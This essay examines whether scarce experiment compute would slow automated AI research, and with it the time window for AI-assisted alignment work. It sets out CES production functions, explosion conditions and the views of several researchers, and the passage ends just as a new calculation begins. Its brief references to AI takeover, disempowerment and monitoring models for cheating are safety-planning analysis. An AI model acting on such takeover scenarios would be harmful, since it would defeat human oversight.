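# Experiment compute as a limit on automated AI research, and what it implies for the time available for AI-assisted alignment

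## What is the alignment window, and why might a shortage of compute lengthen it?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend, including systems that outperform the people who oversee them. No one has a method that clearly works for AI far more capable than humans, and a popular plan is to have AI do much of the work of finding one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's progress toward building an automated AI researcher, an AI system that can do a human AI researcher's work, by March 2028. It adds that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

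The plan to use AI for alignment research works only during the alignment window, the period when AI systems are useful for that research but not yet catastrophically dangerous. Before then, they are too weak to contribute much. Afterward, relying on them means trusting systems that could cause a catastrophe and that nobody has yet learned how to make trustworthy.

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) offers the closest existing definition, a "sweet spot" of capability in which AI systems can radically improve how humanity handles the alignment problem but cannot disempower humanity, given the safeguards around them. He includes help with cybersecurity, monitoring and coordination as well as alignment research. Some of that help may require less capable AI than alignment research does, so his sweet spot may open before the alignment window.

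Neither end of the window is sharply defined. AI already does routine tasks for alignment researchers, such as checking other models' reasoning for signs of cheating, and its usefulness grows gradually. When the window closes depends on safeguards, since better monitoring and security raise the level of capability at which an AI system becomes dangerous. AI could even become dangerous before it is much use to these researchers, in which case there would be no window to lengthen.

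The alignment window is the calendar time AI spends in Carlsmith's sweet spot, which is a band of capability. The window's length is the width of that band divided by the speed at which AI crosses it, so if progress is twice as fast, the window is half as long.

The window's length matters even if automated researchers work fast, because much of what surrounds their work does not speed up with them. People have to check research that they did not do and may not fully follow. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a training run can take three months or more, and that faster progress would leave less time to coordinate on slowing or forgoing dangerous capabilities. Carlsmith worries that AI developers will "blow through the sweet spot" too quickly to benefit from it. In his account, the danger depends on how wide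 the sweet spot is, how fast AI progresses by default, and how well people can slow down if they try. A compute shortage would reduce the default speed without anyone having to agree to a pause.

On some researchers' views, a longer window would help less. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety organization, believe roughly that AI labor will stay unhelpful or unsafe until humans (probably cognitively enhanced ones) have made radical progress on alignment themselves. If so, extra time is useful mainly for the work humans do in it.

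### Where an AI company's compute goes

Compute means computing power. It is the largest operating expense of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports a bill of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. An AI company uses compute in four main ways. It runs experiments to test research ideas, then does a final training run to turn the ideas that worked into a model for release. It serves customers by running the finished model on their requests, which is called inference. It also runs automated researchers, which is inference for the company's own use.

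*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that such runs made up 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to disclose such spending when they listed on the stock exchange. The rest of the spending paid for experiments, but also for synthetic training data and for models that the companies never released. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the computation than of the spending, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

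Customers compete with research for the same chips. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates from press reports that Anthropic's 2025 spending was $4.1 billion for research and development compute and $2.7 billion for inference. Automated researchers are the newest source of demand. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision, has recently doubled about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*).

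Even so, running the AI researchers may not take much of a company's compute. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, a leading company devotes 35% of its compute to experiments and only 5–10% to running the AIs that do the research. Chan and colleagues calculate how many AI researchers OpenAI could run. OpenAI can generate on the order of ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write), and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. The calculation assumes that all of OpenAI's inference compute goes to research and that expert-level AI will take about as much compute to run as current systems. But even the low estimate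 of 2 million is far more than the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ.

Two million researchers would run short of experiments. An experiment in this field usually means training one model with a change and one without it, then comparing the two. Suppose a team thinks it has a better design for the network inside a language model. Using an untested design in the final training run would be reckless, so the team first trains small models of both designs, measures how well each predicts text it has not seen, and repeats the comparison at larger sizes. If the new design keeps its advantage, the team uses it in the final run. Epoch AI notes in its analysis of OpenAI's spending that these trial runs are often called "derisking runs".

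The team cannot stop at one size, because an idea's advantage can change with scale. Epoch AI describes tests of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, against an older design called the LSTM. At a training budget of a quadrillion arithmetic operations, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in its use of compute. At thirty quadrillion, still tiny by the standards of a released model, it was 26 times as efficient. A team that had tested the Transformer only at the smaller size would have badly underestimated its advantage at the larger one. Small tests can also lead a team to overrate an idea. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". So researchers want large tests, which use a lot of compute.

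### Complements and substitutes

How much a shortage of experiments matters depends on how well more thinking can replace them. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other. For example, a house with both gas and electric heating can use more of one when the other runs short. Inputs are complements if each is of little use without the other. In a bakery with one oven, a second baker helps by keeping the oven in use while the first kneads, but each additional baker helps less, until adding another produces no more bread.

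Most real cases fall somewhere between the house and the bakery. Economists place them on a scale with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes; in the formula that dominates this debate, complements imply a ceiling on output however much of the plentiful input one adds. In AI research the bakers are cognitive labor, the thinking, coding and judgment that go into research, whether people or AI systems supply them. The oven is experiment compute. (Clever bakers might also invent a loaf that bakes in half the time, and a good part of the disagreement is about how often automated researchers could do the equivalent.)

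Compute is expected to grow, but it could still be scarce relative to the research workforce. Experiment compute might grow severalfold in a year in which automation multiplies that workforce by a thousand. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. However, a company can't simply order more compute whenever it likes, as Anthropic's stock-market prospectus describes the market as "intensely competitive".

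### Software progress and the feedback loop

This research produces software progress, meaning better algorithms and data. Software progress is measured by how much less training compute a model needs to reach the same capability. If matching last year's best model takes a tenth of the compute this year, software progress was tenfold. Epoch AI's best guess at the current annual rate is also tenfold, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold, and much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Software progress also lets a company train a more capable model on the chips it already has.

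AI contributes to software progress and benefits from it, which creates a feedback loop. When models need less compute to run, a company can run more automated researchers on the same chips, and more efficient training makes the next generation of researchers more capable. This larger, more capable workforce then makes further software progress. Hardware progress can drive a similar loop, but new chips take years to make, whereas a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately. If the software loop speeds up with each turn without added hardware, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

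Chan and colleagues estimate how quickly automated AI research could accelerate software progress. They use historical estimates of how much software progress a given increase in research effort yields, and assume full automation with no limit from compute or data. Under these assumptions, progress reaches ten times its present pace in about a year and a half. An alignment window that fell in such a period would be short. They also note that the acceleration could be slower because ideas get harder to find, some tasks are hard to automate, training runs take time, and research needs data and experiments.

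### The argument for a longer window

The case for a longer window starts from that need for experiments.

1. AI research needs both cognitive labor and experiments.
2. Automation multiplies the cognitive labor but not the experiment compute.
3. Software progress therefore speeds up by less than the number of researchers grows.
4. AI then takes longer to pass from useful to dangerous than it would if labor alone set the pace.
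5. That leaves more calendar time for AI-assisted alignment work.

A shortage of compute might make the window longer than it would be if automated researchers had ample compute, but the window could still be much shorter than if humans kept doing all the research.

Writers who defend the first three steps mostly stop there. Epoch AI discusses compute limits to ask whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Others do discuss safety, but they start from the risks of rapid progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) warns that an explosion would by default leave society no time to prepare for dangers such as an AI takeover, and Chan and colleagues have a similar worry. Carlsmith worries about the length of the window, but he expects AI labor to accelerate progress massively, and his argument does not depend on experiment compute.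 The claim that a compute shortage would lengthen the window is an inference from these works taken together.

A compute shortage lengthens the window only if it slows AI progress while AI is useful but not yet dangerous. An earlier slowdown only postpones the window, and a later one comes too late to help. Forethought's best guess is that compute limits would slow an intelligence explosion only a little in its early stages and a lot in its later ones. Extra time also helps less if alignment researchers need the same scarce chips for their experiments.

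Most of the published dispute, though, concerns the earlier steps. Few people dispute that AI research relies on experiments today, but they disagree about how large those experiments have to be. Forethought argues that researchers may learn enough from smaller and smaller ones. It also argues that automation can increase the number of experiments as well as the amount of thinking, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Skeptics of an intelligence explosion can answer that the experiments that matter are near-frontier ones, whose size is a substantial fraction of the largest current training run, and that greater efficiency does not allow more of them. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. They think the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training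 runs, and they say that settling this will take more data.

People who agree that labor and experiments are complements can still disagree about how much this would slow progress, because that depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. In a post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI researchers made the case that compute would limit progress but conceded that they knew of "no good estimate of this key parameter".

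## How does the elasticity of substitution cap the speed of research?

Forethought and the researchers it disagrees with mostly use the same formula and argue about one number in it. The formula is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, which economists use to predict an economy's output from its labor and machinery. For AI research it reads:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

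K is experiment compute, L is cognitive labor, and Y is the pace of software progress. All three equal 1 today, so L = 1,000 means a thousand times today's cognitive labor, and Y = 5 means software progress five times as fast as today's. The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters at the starting point. The disputed number is ρ, the substitution parameter. It carries the same information as the elasticity of substitution σ, on a scale that suits the algebra better:

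σ = 1/(1 − ρ), or equivalently ρ = 1 − 1/σ

At ρ = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes, and Y is a weighted average of K and L. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, σ falls toward zero, and Y approaches the smaller of K and L. The dividing line between substitutes and complements is ρ = 0, or σ = 1. The formula is undefined there because 1/ρ divides by zero, but as ρ approaches 0, Y approaches K^α × L^(1−α), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case.

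Many of the disputed values of ρ are slightly negative. For example, Epoch AI researchers have used an elasticity of 0.7 from studies of American manufacturing, which gives a ρ of about −0.43. Forethought rounds this to −0.4.

### The speed ceiling

Suppose experiment compute stays at K = 1 while cognitive labor grows. Since 1 to any power is 1, the formula becomes:

Y = [α + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as L grows. At ρ = −0.4, it is 0.40 when L is 10, 0.06 when L is 1,000 and 0.004 when L is a million. With unlimited labor the second term vanishes, which leaves the speed ceiling:

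Y → α^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. Without more experiment compute, software progress could never exceed 5.7 times today's speed, however many automated researchers a company ran. At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling. Y is then L^(1−α), so with α = 0.5 each hundredfold increase in labor makes progress ten times as fast.

The table gives the speed-up for various amounts of labor, with α = 0.5 and compute fixed.

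| ρ | σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | about 1,000 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

The ceiling of 2 corresponds to a research project that spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments, one after the other. If the thinking became instantaneous, the project would finish in half the time. Thinking can speed up the project further only by making the experiments more productive, perhaps by choosing better ones or stopping hopeless ones early. A ceiling of 32 means that unlimited thinking could get 32 times as much progress out of each hour of chip time as researchers get now.

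Near ρ = 0, the ceiling is extremely sensitive to ρ. Raising σ from 0.83 to 0.91 lifts the ceiling from 32 to about 1,000. Forethought describes empirical estimates of ρ as "generally messy". The speed-up from a limited increase in labor is much less sensitive. Ten times the labor speeds up research by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 across every value in the table.

Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, and it argues that the exact value within this range makes no significant difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high. When labor has grown a thousandfold, the formula already gives a speed-up of 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if ρ is 0, though Forethought is right that both are large.

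### The compute share

The weight α also affects the ceiling, and it can be measured from how a company divides its research spending. If the company spends its budget well, the last dollar spent on chips brings the same benefit as the last dollar spent on people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proves that each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the company gets 1% more of that input. In the CES formula, the elasticity for compute equals α at the starting point, where K and L are both 1. So α is the compute share at that point, the fraction of research spending that goes to experiment compute instead of researchers.

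The ceiling depends heavily on the compute share, α, which Forethought assumes is 0.5 and treats as a minor detail. At ρ = −0.2, raising α to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6, and reducing it to one-third raises the ceiling to 243. A company that already spends a larger share of its research budget on experiments therefore gains less from abundant AI labor.

As labor becomes plentiful, compute's elasticity rises above α. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, it reaches 0.94 once labor has grown a thousandfold. Doubling labor from there would speed up research by only about 4%.

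### Ideas get harder to find

The CES formula gives the pace of research at a single moment. It does not account for researchers making the easy discoveries first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains that AI developers have largely used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data.

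Growth in staff and computing power has hidden the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect suggest that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If ideas were not getting harder to find, this growth should have made software progress accelerate sharply.

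Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two forces in a law of motion, an equation for how fast software improves:

dA/dt = θA^φ F(K, L)^λ

A is the level of software efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. F(K, L) is research effort, which the CES formula calculates from experiment compute (K) and cognitive labor (L). θ is a scaling constant.

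The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency, θA^(φ−1) F^λ. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as software improves, unless research effort rises to compensate. At φ = 0.5, a hundredfold improvement in software makes the same research effort yield a tenth of the growth rate. At φ = 1, the same effort yields the same growth rate however much software has improved, and above 1 the growth rate rises as software improves.

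The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's efforts when many work at the same time. A λ below 1 lowers the speed ceiling from α^(1/ρ) to α^(λ/ρ). Forethought's ceilings correspond to λ = 1. If λ were 0.5, the ceiling of 32 would fall to 5.7.

### When progress explodes

Once AI can do the research, labor (L) depends on the software. Whitfill and Wu write L as the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers that the company's inference compute can run. As software becomes more efficient, the humans become a negligible part of the total, and L grows in proportion to A.

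How A grows depends on its overall power in the equation. If the power is 1, dA/dt is proportional to A and growth is exponential, like money at a fixed interest rate. If the power is lower, the growth rate falls over time. If it is higher, the growth rate keeps rising and A reaches infinity in a finite time. Nobody expects A to become infinite in reality. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such equations can describe a real process well over some range and then fail as the process nears its limits.

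Whitfill and Wu hold all compute fixed and derive a separate condition for explosive growth in each case. They use γ for the compute share, which we called α above.

- **If σ < 1, growth explodes only if φ > 1.** Labor can grow forever, but research effort stops at its ceiling. After that, growth can accelerate only if each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case a fixed number of human researchers would also have produced an explosion, which is why Whitfill and Wu find the condition "fairly implausible".
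- **If σ = 1, growth explodes if φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1.** There is no ceiling, but only the labor part of research effort grows, so the fixed compute dilutes the benefit.
- **If σ > 1, growth explodes if φ + λ > 1.** Labor can replace compute so well that the shortage eventually stops mattering. Taken literally, a σ above 1 means that researchers could make progress without running any experiments at all.

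Most of this literature expresses the last condition, φ + λ > 1, in terms of the returns to software research, r = λ/(1 − φ). This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. As long as φ is below 1, the condition is the same as r > 1. If r is above 1, doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency. The company can then run more than twice as many automated researchers, which is more than enough for the next doubling. If r is below 1, each round of progress adds less research effort than the next round needs.

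In the Cobb-Douglas case, the same algebra gives (1 − γ)r > 1, where γ is the compute share. So r must exceed 2 if the compute share is one-half, and 3 if it is two-thirds. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) makes this adjustment with a compute share of about two-thirds and finds effective returns below 1. For σ < 1, no value of r is high enough while φ stays below 1.

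Estimates of r are too uncertain to show whether it exceeds these thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. They take both to grow roughly threefold a year, which makes r about 1. If software progress is tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the same division gives 2.1. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in only 49% of his simulations, even though his model ignores the need for experiment compute. Forethought is more confident, judging the returns "comfortably good enough" for an explosion if ρ = 0 (σ = 1). So people can agree that σ is 1 and still disagree about whether progress would explode.

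The result for σ < 1 also relies on the simplifying assumption that better software does not increase the supply of useful experiments. Forethought argues that this supply can grow in step with software efficiency, which skeptics deny. If it did, both inputs would grow together and the condition would be φ + λ > 1 for any value of σ.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, raises a problem for the more permissive cases. A constant λ implies that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, finds this implausible. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, make and test improvements in sequence. Better tools for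 dividing up the work would raise this limit on speed, but if those tools improve too slowly, automation would speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. The limit would apply even at a company with plenty of compute.

Ord objects that growth can reach infinity on a finite date only if the time taken by each feedback loop, from one generation of AI to the next, shrinks rapidly toward zero. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, so ruling out a literal singularity does not rule out very fast progress.

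### A long-run explosion and a temporary speed-up

The explosion conditions describe the long run, as A grows without limit. Tadepalli defines an explosion this way to distinguish a self-sustaining acceleration from a temporary rise in the growth rate. But the temporary rise may matter more for the alignment window, which covers only a limited stretch of progress and depends on the speed over that stretch.

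Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) first argues that a huge automated workforce would make progress much faster than today, then separately considers whether progress would keep accelerating. The first claim does not depend on continued acceleration.

Suppose α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, so the ceiling is 32, and automation multiplies cognitive labor by 1,000 overnight. After that, the automated workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency while all the compute stays fixed. For λ = 1, the table compares the pace of software progress in this case with a Cobb-Douglas case, relative to the pace just before automation.

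| Software improvement since automation | ρ = −0.2, r = 2 | ρ = −0.2, r = 1 | ρ = 0, r = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 10 | 10 | 32 |
| 10-fold | 4.8 | 1.5 | 32 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 0.2 | 32 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.7 | 0.02 | 32 |

Neither of the first two processes can explode, because σ and φ are both below 1, but both start at ten times the pace before automation. When r is 2, progress stays faster than it was before automation until software has improved about 500-fold. If software used to improve tenfold a year, the first hundredfold improvement takes less than six months instead of two years. If AI became dangerous within that hundredfold improvement, it would do so long before the slowdown could help. When r is 1, the period of faster progress is much shorter, and most of it is over once software has improved tenfold.

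Conversely, a process can satisfy an explosion condition and still be slow for years. In the Cobb-Douglas case with α = 0.5 and an r of about 2.2, just above the threshold, if automation multiplies labor by only 10, progress starts at 3.2 times the old pace. It accelerates forever, but the pace doesn't double until software has improved a millionfold. Over the first tenfold improvement, this explosive process is slower than the one in the table's first column, which is bound to fizzle out.

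A temporary burst can also have causes other than compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" that end because AI can improve only some of the algorithms in a system. Suppose training a model involves two processes, and AI vastly reduces the compute needed for one of them. The other soon accounts for nearly all the compute used, so further work on the first achieves almost nothing. Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

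In practice, experiment compute would keep growing, which changes what follows the burst. When labor is abundant, research effort is roughly the ceiling multiplied by K, so tripling experiment compute triples research effort. Software progress then settles at a rate that depends on r and on the growth of experiment compute. If r is 2 and experiment compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, software efficiency improves about 11-fold a year (3.3 squared), which is close to Epoch AI's best guess for today's rate. As long as ρ is negative, its exact value affects only the size and length of the burst, not this eventual rate.

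However, compute growth might speed up, because AI that raises economic output also helps pay for more chips and research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include this second feedback loop in a model of the wider economy. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

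## Why do Epoch AI researchers and others expect compute to hold automated researchers back?

In their March 2025 post *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Epoch AI researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett conceded that they had no good estimate of the elasticity. The post is mainly about economics. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs, and much less by doing research. AI research is a possible exception, because AI that improves its own software could set off a "software-only singularity", or software intelligence explosion.

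Epoch AI researchers had earlier estimated how quickly ideas get harder to find in several kinds of software. If researchers' effort were the only input, those estimates implied roughly even odds of a singularity. Erdil and Barnett call the assumption that effort alone is enough "most likely incorrect". They think improving software by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) also takes data from experiments, which more thinking can only partly replace. Once automated researchers had made the most of the available chips, further progress would have to wait for new ones. AI could speed up chipmaking, but only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in much of the rest of the economy.

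The post appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, whose posts "reflect the views of their authors", so it is not Epoch AI's official position. Erdil wrote in 2025 that many people at Epoch AI expected much faster progress than he did. He and Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's founders, have since left and started Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

### Compute and software have grown together

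Erdil and Barnett note that, of the kinds of software they compared, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Besiroglu made the argument at greater length on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *AGI is still 30 years away*. He said that traditional software improves by roughly 30% a year, close to the pace of hardware, and that AI algorithms improved at a similar rate until the deep learning era, then sped up when compute did.

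The pattern suggests that compute matters for software progress, but as Erdil and Barnett acknowledge, it can't show how strongly compute and labor complement each other. In the CES formula, tripling both inputs triples the pace of progress whatever the value of ρ. Both inputs did grow, since AI companies were hiring quickly as well as buying chips. The growth rates also match less closely now that Epoch AI's best guess for software progress is tenfold a year.

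To measure the elasticity, researchers would need to see one input grow a lot while the other stayed fixed. Besiroglu told Patel that this rarely happens, because such lopsided growth is usually wasteful, and he described the existing data as "really just quite poor". He knew of AI companies with several pretraining teams that differed in size and compute, and he wanted the companies to publish the results, though even those would not have changed his mind much.

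As further clues that progress depends on compute, Besiroglu said that new algorithms tend to come from companies with many chips, and that several of the most important ones are ways of using chips better. His examples were the Transformer, which exploits parallel computing; FlashAttention, a faster way to run one of the Transformer's main operations; and the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Patel objected that companies with less compute have beaten companies with more, as OpenAI did when it overtook Google DeepMind. Erdil replied that if both inputs are necessary, a shortage of either can hold a company back, so a badly run company can waste its chips.

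That reply is fair, but it also weakens Besiroglu's first clue. Companies with the most chips can also hire many of the best researchers, so their success could come from either input. And FlashAttention came from a university group at Stanford.

### An elasticity borrowed from factories

Erdil and Barnett give only one number for the elasticity, 0.7, which the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated in 2014 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. An elasticity of 0.7 means that if wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machinery, manufacturers use about 7% more machinery per worker. From this figure, Erdil and Barnett infer that a software-only singularity would fizzle out "after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency".

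Erdil and Barnett don't show their calculation, but the model from the previous section gives a similar answer. With an elasticity of 0.7 and a compute share of one-half, the speed ceiling is 5 times the old pace. If automation again multiplies cognitive labor by 1,000 overnight while compute stays fixed, progress starts at 4.5 times the old pace. It returns to the old pace once software has improved about fivefold if the returns to software research (r) are 1, or 24-fold if r is 2. So their conclusion holds if returns are near 1 and is somewhat too strong if they are higher.

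The ceiling also depends on compute's share of research spending. At the same elasticity, it is 2.6 if experiments take two-thirds of spending and 13 if they take one-third.

Erdil and Barnett offer the figure from factories only as an example of how common it is for inputs to be complements. Erdil told Patel that a country that runs out of aluminum can build aircraft from worse metals and accept that they burn more fuel, because one material can often stand in for another. He expects labor and capital to be much harder to swap because they are different kinds of thing. He compared them to an army's leadership and its number of soldiers, since a brilliant general with 100 soldiers will not get very far.

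The manufacturing elasticity is a reasonable starting assumption in the absence of anything better, but it only weakly supports a precise ceiling. Manufacturers adjust to ordinary differences in wages and prices, whereas automation might multiply cognitive labor a thousandfold. Over such a range, the elasticity could fall as the easy ways to save compute run out, or rise as researchers redesign their methods around a shortage. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks the analogy with manufacturing understates what abundant labor could do, and other researchers have since tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' own data.

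### Automation without a surge

Scientists have long automated parts of their work. Software libraries spare them from writing standard code, language models write much of the rest, and laboratory equipment saves physical labor. Erdil and Barnett observed in 2025 that none of this had caused an explosion of progress, and judged the benefits "rather marginal". They took this as a sign that the tasks within research complement one another.

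But they admit that this is weak evidence about compute. If programming takes a third of a researcher's time and becomes instantaneous, the researcher works only 1.5 times as fast, even with unlimited chips, because the other two-thirds of the job takes as long as before. Automated researchers would remove that limit by doing the whole job. Whether a shortage of experiments would then hold them back is a separate question.

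The observation is also out of date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that AI progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A doubling is more than marginal, though still well below a ceiling of 5.

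Erdil and Barnett acknowledged that the evidence was too poor to rule out an elasticity of 1 or more, which would make a singularity possible. But they argued that people should treat a software-only singularity as unlikely by default, because inputs are complements in most cases economists have studied.

### Data, judgment and longer timelines

A month later, Erdil (2025) used the same argument in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* to support a forecast. His median for AI automating all remote work was about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of its happening within 10. He estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people can do remotely, and treated AI revenue of that size as the sign of full automation. If the revenue of NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. He expected growth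 to slow instead, as it did for internet companies after 2000.

The main threat to such a forecast is a sudden acceleration in software, so he needed a reason to doubt one. Compute was part of it. Erdil thought that most important software innovations not only take a lot of compute to discover but also work only at large scale. If so, a company that stopped adding compute could not even count on software progress at today's rate. (Anson Ho of Epoch AI has since developed this point about scale.)

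The other shortage Erdil named was real-world data, such as records of AI systems doing actual jobs, which companies collect by deploying them. He told Patel that AI companies have been drawing on some 30 years of accumulated internet text, and that training a leading model on only 100 billion tokens would be very difficult. Real-world data is a third input, separate from thinking and chips, so a lack of it could slow automated researchers even if they found ways to learn a great deal from few experiments. But a shortage would not slow the many improvements, such as faster code, that need no new data.

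Erdil described his own arguments as "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, in the next decade, software progress would run ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. He thought there was about a 50% chance of a singularity if his arguments were wrong. Together, these estimates imply that he saw at least a 20% chance that they were wrong.

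Nathan Lambert, who helped train the open language model Tülu 3, reaches a similar conclusion from experience. In *State of play of AI progress*, a response to AI 2027 in his newsletter Interconnects, he describes AI research as messy. Researchers look through data, build intuitions and sometimes bet a large training run on a hunch. While working on Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that a researcher could not have reached by steadily improving a score. He expects AI to be good at raising scores and much worse at having the kind of idea that led people to train GPT-3.

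Lambert also thinks that AI research can't become self-sustaining because its progress has depended too much on growing compute, but much of his argument is about judgment. *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026) argues that a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four AI agents, but that only some people can make use of 30 or 40, and few could think of 300 tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem. Copies of one model also tend to have similar ideas and so duplicate each other's work, which a low λ represents in the law of motion. He thinks the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments ultimately limit progress.

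Some of these limits would outlast others. If AI systems acquired good research judgment, Lambert's objection about intuition would no longer apply, but experiments would still take time. The alignment window might then open slowly, while human judgment still held research back, and close quickly. This is an inference from Lambert's and Erdil's arguments, since neither discusses the window.

### Competition for the same chips

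Automated researchers run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, which the argument so far has left out. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* bases its case on this competition for chips. Its very rough guess is that 60% of an AI company's compute goes to customers, 20% to the largest training run, 10% to experiments and 10% to other uses, including safety research. It expects the chips for automated researchers to come out of the share for experiments.

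Each copy would then have to contribute more than the experiments it displaced. Researchers already have long lists of ideas they want to test, so a company gains nothing from an AI whose ideas are slightly worse than theirs. Inference Magazine concludes that the company should run no copies if the AI's ideas are only as good as those of the best human researchers.

Sholto Douglas, then a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, guessed that the program would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute", which suggests that the displaced experiments are valuable. Taken literally, his guess implies that adding labor alone would speed up progress only a little. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the compute share would be about 0.7, so each tenfold increase in labor would only double the pace of progress. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, progress could be at most 1.7 times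 as fast, however much labor was added. But the guess was offhand, and it seems to cover all of the program's compute, including final training runs.

Other researchers have guessed that compute matters less. Patel cited an informal survey by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, in which AI researchers said they would still make a third as much progress with a thirtieth of their compute. This is hard to reconcile with Douglas's figure. If compute and labor are complements, losing compute should hurt more than gaining it helps, yet these researchers expected to lose less from a thirtyfold cut than Douglas expected to gain from a tenfold increase. Erdil doubted that such guesses mean much, because a single researcher who lost compute would still benefit from the discoveries of everyone who kept theirs, and no one has seen what happens when the whole industry has a thirtieth of its compute.

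Inference Magazine argues more generally that compute must be the limit. Chips cost AI companies billions of dollars a year, far more than any one researcher's salary, so a sensible chief scientist hires until the staff have enough ideas to keep every chip busy. This explains why researchers always feel short of compute, but it doesn't show that more thinking would be useless, because a chip can be busy running a badly chosen experiment.

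We can test the rule about running zero copies with the CES formula, assuming an elasticity of 0.7, a compute share of one-half, and copies that work as well as today's researchers.

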